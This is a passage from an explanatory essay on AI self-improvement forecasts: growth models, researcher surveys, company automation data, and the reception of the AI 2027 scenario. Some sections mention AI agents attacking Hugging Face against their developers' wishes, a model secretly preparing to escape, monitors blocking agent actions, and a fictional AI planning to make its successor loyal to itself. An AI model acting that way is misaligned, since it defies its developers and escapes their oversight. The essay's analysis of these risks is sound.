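These models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design a change and then train or modify a system before the improved system can start work on the next change. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, where the curve goes straight up.

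Suppose each trip takes at least a day. At most 365 trips then fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount of ability, so the AI's ability at the end of the year is still finite, however large the gains were. Growth can reach an asymptote only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, which requires the time per trip to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Trips of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit into one year. Trips of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

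The size of the gains has surprisingly little effect on whether growth reaches an asymptote, where ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If trips around the loop shorten fast enough, adding a fixed amount of ability each time is enough. If they don't, even squaring the AI's ability on every trip produces no asymptote, though growth is still far faster than exponential. Ord considers this faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote the normal result when each trip raises ability by a larger percentage than the last, because the time a real loop takes is unlikely to shrink to nothing.

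When r = 2, software is supposed to double in about half a day by its twentieth doubling. If training a new system takes at least a month, the company can't get there one doubling at a time. Each new system would have to deliver many doublings at once, and more than the system before it.

An AI can already complete some improvement cycles in seconds by redesigning its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and organize its work. But Ord expects such quick gains to run out soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

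Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If researchers made training thirty times more efficient, they could use part of the gain to finish each run in a third of the time and the rest to build a system ten times larger. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. Ord accepts that training could get faster for a while, but thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum. Forethought also expects eventual physical limits, so the two differ mainly over how much progress would come before them.

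If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks an explosion might go through distinct phases. Progress would speed up while machines take over the loop from people. Once the loop is as short as it can get, growth would settle into a very fast but steady exponential, then level off as improvements run out. Only the handover from people to machines would have the acceleration that gives an intelligence explosion its name. The later phase might still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

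Ord also warns against reading too much into early measurements. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing the pattern would never produce an asymptote. Whether growth will reach an asymptote depends on the whole future curve, which no finite amount of data can determine without strong assumptions about its shape. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the loop was getting.

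### Putting a story into the equation

The simple model can be used to test whether the pace of a story makes sense. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic research speeds up from 10 times its normal pace in June 2027 to 25 times in August. Those two months would contain about 2.7 years of ordinary progress. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year (Aschenbrenner's figure), their efficiency would double a little over four times in that period. In the simple model, that many doublings raise the pace from 10 to 25 times normal if r is about 1.4. The rise to 50 times by September implies an r of about 1.3.

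Both values are within Forethought's range, so this part of the story is less wild than it may seem. But the range also includes values below 1, at which the same research effort would slow down over the summer. The model lets someone who doubts the story say which number they doubt and what evidence would change their mind. Without it, two readers could argue about the whole plot without discovering that they disagree about whether small experiments are good enough.

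The model can't test much else in the story. It starts when AI has already taken over the research, so it gives no date for the beginning. The same curve would fit an American company, a Chinese government project or a group of firms sharing their software. The model also measures only the amount of research that AI does. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI workers soars while each remains about as clever as before. The equations don't represent the AI's goals, so an obedient system and one secretly preparing to escape can follow the same curve until the second one acts.

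The models also mostly leave out how people would respond once they noticed an intelligence explosion beginning. Forethought mentions that governments could restrict AI research whenever progress seemed frighteningly fast and relax the rules whenever it seemed slow, much as many tightened and loosened lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Progress might then stay close to a steady exponential for years, which the simple model produces only if r is exactly 1.

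## What researchers and laboratories report so far

The simple growth model begins after AI has taken over the research, so it can't explain how that happens. The people who do the research now might know more about it. Since mid-2025, some of them have told interviewers what they expect, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how much of their research they hand to AI.

### Agreement about the first stretch

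*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first makes human researchers faster, mainly by writing code. It then takes over whole pieces of a project while people set the direction, and eventually runs complete cycles of research by itself. One professor predicted that companies would then try to remove humans from the process, because humans would be the slowest part.

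After that point, the predictions diverged. Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often thought a breakthrough was still missing. Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Field and colleagues quote one company scientist as the best summary of the shared path. He compared what follows to an event horizon and said he "can't see what it looks like".

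Some people also suggested ways to track the first part of the path. The same scientist suggested the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He thought AI might reach 40-hour tasks in spring 2027, after five doublings of about four months each. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured at least 16 hours for one model. The scientist's forecast is holding up well so far, but it covers only this first part, on which most people agreed.

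Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who find the subject silly were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, although the interviewers asked for people who would disagree. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the positions shown in the charts. The interviewers also asked everyone about *AI 2027* and summarized it for those who didn't know it. Their script put open questions first, so this probably didn't create the agreement. But *AI 2027* had come out earlier that year and describes nearly the same path, so some of the seventeen may have been repeating its story.

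The researchers at leading companies said that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that raising it at a university risks ridicule. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched one objection after another fail. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and some company staff acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies. These explanations show why opinion differs between the two groups, but not which group is right. Working with the newest systems should help people judge what those systems can do, but it is much less clear that it helps them predict what happens once AI does all the research.

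A year later, specialists still disagreed about what would follow. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026. Its members had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist, concluded that they weren't imagining the same scenario. He distinguishes three outcomes of a successful takeoff:

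- a much stronger version of today's AI, which still acts mostly through computers
- AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow
- AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp at all

He knew of nobody who had thought much about which of these to expect. This was only one group, and most of its members were sceptical of the whole idea, but they had come to an event largely about it.

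### Four pictures of automation

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half workshop for company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how AI would take over AI research. The workshop report, published in January 2026, describes four such pictures.

| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | Human researchers |
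|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, and eventually all of it | AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times | Drop out |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | The gains are too small to produce further gains, and ability levels off early | Do less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work, such as coding and running experiments | The remaining work limits the pace | Stay closely involved |
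| Expanding pie | Some kinds of work, while progress keeps requiring new kinds | It may be very fast | Remain central |

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of a research project instantly. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the project goes at most five times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster rather than instantly, the project goes only about 3.6 times faster. In the intelligence explosion scenario, AI soon learns to do the remaining 20% as well.

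CSET adapted its charts of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from a post by Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. People often contrast the essay with *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, people still have to build products, adopt them and reorganize their work. They expect much of human work to shift towards directing and checking AI. Their view suggests that automating a task in a research laboratory would leave people with other work that progress still needs.

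Narayanan also argues that a shortage of real-world data will limit the pace, because a model can reason perfectly from wrong assumptions. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson is less sure the shortage will slow AI research itself, where companies can record their own staff. If both are right, the loop could speed up inside a company while a lack of data still slowed AI's effects elsewhere.

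The four pictures are hard to tell apart at first, because in all of them AI takes over some tasks and research gets faster. CSET also found that each camp could explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress saw a feedback loop gaining strength. Those who expected slow progress thought AI was doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and would soon run out of them. CSET concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

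Evidence can still count against specific claims. In Transformer's article, published around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Ege Erdil of Mechanize said that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks by itself. That now looks wrong. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Erdil also said that automating research effort wouldn't produce enormous progress without more chips, and that claim remains unsettled.

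### What the companies have measured

Nearly all the figures from 2026 come from companies measuring themselves. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, includes data on the company's code and experiments. In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

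Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude was at least doing large chunks of it under close direction. None was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI said that month in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much its researchers spend on coding agents. Spending rose steeply from late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

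| Measure | Who measured it | Before | Latest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | The 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | The same |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic, as reported by Raj | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | The company rated its own work |
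| Median researcher's daily spending on coding agents | OpenAI, as reproduced by Willison | Near zero, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 | A cost, not a result |

None of these measures shows how fast AI is improving. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. In an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, METR noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. If METR is right, the absence of level 5 work is less reassuring.

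In one Anthropic test, Claude has to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another Anthropic test, teams of Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

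Claude looks weaker when it has to choose a direction. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a human had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed drew a similar distinction between ideas and execution. Anthropic thinks progress could compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because most advances come from many small steps.

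Anthropic has also run into Amdahl's law. Claude writes code so fast that human review has become a bottleneck. The company now uses Claude to review code too, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People who expect slow progress can cite the bottleneck as evidence, though those who expect an explosion can reply that Anthropic is already trying to automate it.

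Outsiders can check very little of this. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and improved the model when he asked. The AI had only a small amount of computing power, and the model it made was far less capable than itself. As Conitzer says, this mostly shows that AI can carry out the steps, and doesn't establish that it can have radically new ideas.

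### Whether the loop can sustain itself

People agree that AI now contributes to AI research but disagree about when to call this recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) lists some who use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, and others who reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully automatic. Two METR researchers and seven other economists avoided the problem by asking the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips.

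In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace the effect of one extra point of AI ability through the feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

1. Suppose one extra point makes AI research 15% more productive.
2. They take the returns to research (r) to be about 1, so software eventually becomes about 15% more efficient.
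3. Past data suggest that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points of ability, so a 15% gain adds roughly one point.

At 15%, each point therefore produces the next one. Above 15%, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips, and below it the loop fades unless something else sustains it.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. AI ability rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

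This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. They chose r = 1 because they assumed software efficiency and research effort were each tripling every year. But they also list an estimate of tenfold yearly growth in efficiency. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

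Productivity may also have grown faster recently than the average suggests. If it doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four added about 19%. METR says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation still shows which data would help most: how fast software efficiency is improving inside the companies, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies haven't published enough of this data for outsiders to do the calculation properly.

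Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Mythos Preview beat human researchers' decisions 64% of the time, a result that Cunningham and colleagues list among the best evidence for acceleration. They don't mention that Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human went wrong.

Even a real acceleration might be short or narrow. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Many observers think that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might also improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without improving much at anything else.

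### How the stories fare

The record so far fits the company stories best. Companies started the loop on purpose, coding came first, and AI's share of the work grew while people were still in charge. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and no single event marked the beginning. This is what one would expect if Christiano is right that mediocre AI arrives before great AI.

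What laboratories report so far fits poorly with the idea that the first AI able to improve AI would be a lone program rewriting its own code unobserved. Thousands of employees, customers and journalists have watched the current systems develop. The seed AI stories could still turn out to describe a later stage. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm that will look unimpressive until very late, so figures about language models can't confirm or refute his prediction.

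We can conclude much less about speed from these reports. Going from automating 26% of tasks to 100% might take a few months if the remaining tasks are like the ones already automated, or many years if they are harder. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* is far larger than any that companies have reported.

The stories in which nobody notices the beginning look partly wrong, because people outside the companies know that the loop has begun, and executives have publicly argued about slowing it down. But outsiders know this mostly because companies chose to tell them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees thought companies would want to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce chips for their own research, although investors would press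 for products to sell. CSET warns that a huge acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside the companies.

The staff could lose track too, as they do in *AI 2027*. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, of which about 50 reach a human.

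Nobody has yet tested what a research explosion would do to the outside world. Some people at the CSET workshop thought it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would first need a lot of data from each new field. CSET suggests watching how much data AI needs to learn a new task, and whether simulations or automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error. If AI can learn from little data and needs few real experiments, the effects could spread soon after AI research accelerates. Otherwise there would be a delay, which might give governments time to respond. Most of the older stories skip this delay, and the protein story requires almost no delay.

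### The first hostile act

These measures of automation, like the growth models, show nothing about what an AI is trying to do. Evidence about the break (an AI's first act in the outside world against its developers' wishes) has to come from incidents and monitoring.

The clearest case so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came before the acceleration. The agents failed to stay hidden or gain a lasting advantage. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI discovered the attack and paused some of its training. So an AI's first serious act against its developers' wishes can leave people able to respond. But the older stories are mainly about an act that people can't undo, and this attack is little help in judging how likely such an act is.

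Monitoring data are harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic's system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. That count may include harmless mistakes, and it leaves out any hostile actions the monitor missed.

The acceleration could still make a later break more likely. Anthropic says that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour their developers didn't intend, might compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also says that better models might solve the problem, and that this is among the things it is least certain about. *AI 2027* describes a version of the first possibility, in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. To detect this, a company would have to test whether each new model had picked up unwanted aims from the model that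 helped build it, which the share of research that Claude leads doesn't measure.

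## How scenarios come to be read as predictions

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, calls its story a "best guess" on its front page, and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. A reader could reasonably conclude that its authors expected superintelligence in December 2027, when it arrives in the story. If no company has automated its AI research by the end of that year, many people will conclude that *AI 2027* was wrong, though its authors can truthfully answer that most of them expected automation to take longer.

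### What the authors expected

When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI better than the top human experts at practically all mental work.) In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he and the rest of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland has since given the same figure for his own view at the time, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, says that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as depicted, with one possible exception.

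When the team began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and at publication he still considered that the most likely single year. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland recalled writing most of the first draft in early 2024. His own median at the time was 2038, eleven years after the story was set.

The authors were also much more confident in some parts of the plot than in others. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. He thinks they gave only 10% or 20% to the particular goals their AI develops. In the ending they consider more likely, AI kills almost everyone, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. The story presents all of these events as things that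 happen, so a reader who skips the notes can't tell how likely the authors thought each one was.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The most likely year for an event (the mode) can be well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened (the median). This tends to be true of AGI forecasts because AGI can't arrive in the past but might take many decades. Lifland gives another reason. He expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer.

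Suppose a forecaster gives these chances at the start of 2026. The figures are invented.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 71% |
| Later or never | 29% | – |

In this forecast, the most likely single year for AGI is 2027, and the median is late 2030. A writer who turns the forecast into a story has to set it in some year, and 2027 is a natural choice. Yet the forecaster sees a 77% chance that AGI will come after 2027 or not at all.

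Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. Only the 77% chance assigned to later years remains. The new median is the year in which the chances from 2028 onwards add up to half of that, or 38.5%, which happens in 2033. The median has therefore moved three years later, while the mode has moved only one year, to 2028. A journalist who compared the old mode with the new median would report a delay of six years, even though the forecaster never changed the relative chances of the remaining years.

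Subtracting one median from another is just as risky. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his medians for AI that automates coding and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both forecasts have long tails toward later dates, and adding an uncertain gap to an uncertain first date moves the AGI median later by more than the median gap.

### The model behind the date

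Alongside the story, the team published a mathematical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. The physicist titotal, who had questioned the nanotechnology in the older stories, went through the model's code and found serious problems.

One of the model's two methods extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. It started from 15 minutes. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

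4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so on this curve AI can complete tasks of any length, even a trillion years, in under four years. The starting point makes surprisingly little difference. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035. titotal also objected that the team had treated the 10% as certain, when the result depends heavily on it, and had very little evidence for this curve over other possible ones.

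Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty. They withdrew one of their arguments for the curve and admitted that a graph they had shared online didn't represent the model's typical output. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better model. Their own updated model gave medians of 2029 and 2030. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms but almost none of the arguments against doing this kind of forecasting. In July 2025, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

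The date in AI 2027 came before the model, although readers of a story with a model attached will naturally assume that the model produced it. Lifland says the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly meant to explain the team's reasoning and led to few changes in the story. Kokotajlo has said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. titotal's criticism therefore removes some of the support for 2027, but the date rested largely on Kokotajlo's judgement from the start.

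### A wide audience and an unintended lesson

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that this was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was pleased that many readers now took the possibility of fast progress more seriously. But some had fixed on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

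Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up under the control of Chinese AI.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what this answer meant. One thought the story had failed completely, because its long arms-race plot had overshadowed its concern with safety and left Vance worried about losing to China. Another replied that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was encouraging that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause. We can't tell from his answer how the story affected him, because nobody knows what he would have said before reading it.

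*AI 2027* was not meant to persuade readers that the United States should race. It says that its hopeful ending isn't a recommendation, but that the decision to slow down in that ending is better than the decision to race. Even so, the plot gives some support to the case for racing. Lifland told AXRP that in the hopeful ending, the American AI has the aims its makers intended, while the Chinese AI doesn't. The American lead therefore matters a great deal in that ending.

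In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks the story speeds up the race it was meant to slow. If people believe AGI is close, AI companies can raise more money, and if people fear China, hawks in the United States and China have a reason to support those companies. Marcus approves of the wish to shake people out of their passivity, but compares the result to a Michael Crichton thriller, crafted to look like science. For example, he notes that the story describes a presidential briefing on the fictional AI Agent-3 instead of properly explaining how anyone could build it.

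Marcus also estimates the probability of the darkest ending by supposing that it needs eight independent longshots, each with a 5% chance, which gives 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described. A late step may also only delay the outcome, as Marcus acknowledges elsewhere in the essay. His first longshot was AI that really helps AI research by the end of 2025. Judging by what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported since, that happened by then or within months afterward.

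Marcus disagrees with AI 2027 about the evidence less than his tone suggests. He accepts that its appendix makes a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, but objects that it doesn't show that it will, which AI 2027 never claimed to show. He expects AGI later than the scenario does, perhaps by decades, but can't promise that it won't arrive within ten years. Much of his complaint is that telling the story as a thriller obscures this uncertainty.

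### What happened when the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of both men's medians for AGI.

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
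| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

News outlets reported the later dates. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine *Inc* wrote that the expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This is wrong even about the story's plot, in which the AI kills people in 2030.

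The AI Futures Project complained of three errors. Several articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the date a new model gave when every input was set to its median. Some also attributed that model's displayed date to Kokotajlo, although the date was based on Lifland's inputs. The project accepted some blame for the second error because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

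The newspapers exaggerated a real change. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, while his most likely year had moved less, to 2028 or 2029. Lifland's median had moved even further than Kokotajlo's. The headlines also left out the longer history. By the project's own rough reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and before the recent shift it had moved more than forty years in the other direction.

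Then the dates moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The project defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone comes before AGI, so comparing mid-2028 with the AGI dates in the table would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

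Old estimates also keep circulating. The AXRP interview with Lifland appeared in August 2026, but he had recorded it before the April update, so even its first listeners heard dates that the authors had already abandoned.

### What a grading can confirm

The project has also compared its story with events, estimating that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace. It later put the figure at about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

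Stretching the story's calendar converts these figures into dates. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028, and superintelligence would follow in spring 2029 instead of December 2027. At 90%, both milestones would be only three or four months late. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the story's pace depends on AI speeding up its own development. If AI were somewhat less useful for research than it is in the story, the later stages could be delayed far more than the early ones.

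Some of the graded claims are precise. For mid-2025, *AI 2027* forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. By August, the best reported scores were about 60% and 75%. Anyone can check such numbers, which is an advantage over stories that give none.

It is unclear how much test scores reveal about an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to it. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Barnett's company, Mechanize. But Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, so high scores should count somewhat in their favour.

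So far the project has graded only the part of the story that mostly extends existing trends. In the simple growth model, an explosion and a slowdown can look almost the same over the first few doublings, so a pace of 90% in 2026 is compatible with either. A very low pace would be more informative, because it would rule out the story's dates whatever happened later.

Measuring how fast AI improves also doesn't test a scenario's plot. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a member of the AI 2027 team wrote that he now thought the race between companies was closer than he had realized, which counts against a story with one clear leader. AI could improve exactly on schedule while several companies stayed level. The theft of one company's model, or one committee's vote, would then matter much less.

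### Whether disclaimers work

Yudkowsky and Soares state outright that the Sable story isn't a prediction, so the response to their book is a rough test of whether such disclaimers help. Barnett and colleagues evidently didn't mistake its parables for forecasts, since they complained that the book makes too few testable predictions about AI systems. That is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about *AI 2027*. El Louadi grouped the book with *AI 2027* as speculation that distracts people from present harms, and saying that a story isn't a prediction doesn't answer that objection.

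The disclaimers in *AI 2027* seem to have worked less well than Yudkowsky and Soares's. *AI 2027* said that it was uncertain and wasn't recommending anything, but newspapers still reported a failed prophecy and some readers took it as advice to beat China. Leaving the year out of their title may have protected Yudkowsky and Soares's story better than their disclaimer did, because no newspaper could report that the year had changed.

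Neither case reveals much about ordinary readers. In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, which suggests that a disclaimer may have little effect on someone absorbed in the plot. No survey seems to have asked readers of either story what they thought its authors were claiming.

### Remedies

A percentile is easy to state. If the front page had said that the story was faster than the authors expected, with about an 80% chance of slower progress, a reader in 2028 could judge whether a miss was surprising. Alexander gave the percentile on his blog, but the front page had no note about the modal year and the longer medians until the authors added one in November 2025. However, a single percentile covers only the speed of events, and it can't represent the whole team, because the story was much closer to Kokotajlo's expectations than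 to Lifland's.

Predictions that don't tell a story also need a stated probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, notes that it isn't clear how probable Anthropic thinks this is, although phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%. Redwood expects that by the middle of 2027 the prediction will clearly have proved false. If it does, the lack of a stated probability will make it hard to tell whether Anthropic was badly wrong or had only described something it thought possible.

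Writing several endings has helped less. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a second one partly to avoid seeming too confident in the first, and partly to work out what success would require. They also tried to write a version in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't think of politics for it that seemed realistic. The two published endings split too late in the story to show how uncertain the team was about the date. Marcus complained that the authors "don't describe any other scenarios", and he mentioned the second ending only in a footnote.

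Date ranges convey uncertainty better than single years, but they are hard to fit into a headline. Lifland told AXRP that he saw roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or longer. The project's website lets visitors see whole distributions like this one, but journalists still picked out the single number it showed by default and assumed it was Kokotajlo's. The project has since made his numbers the default, which at least makes that attribution correct.

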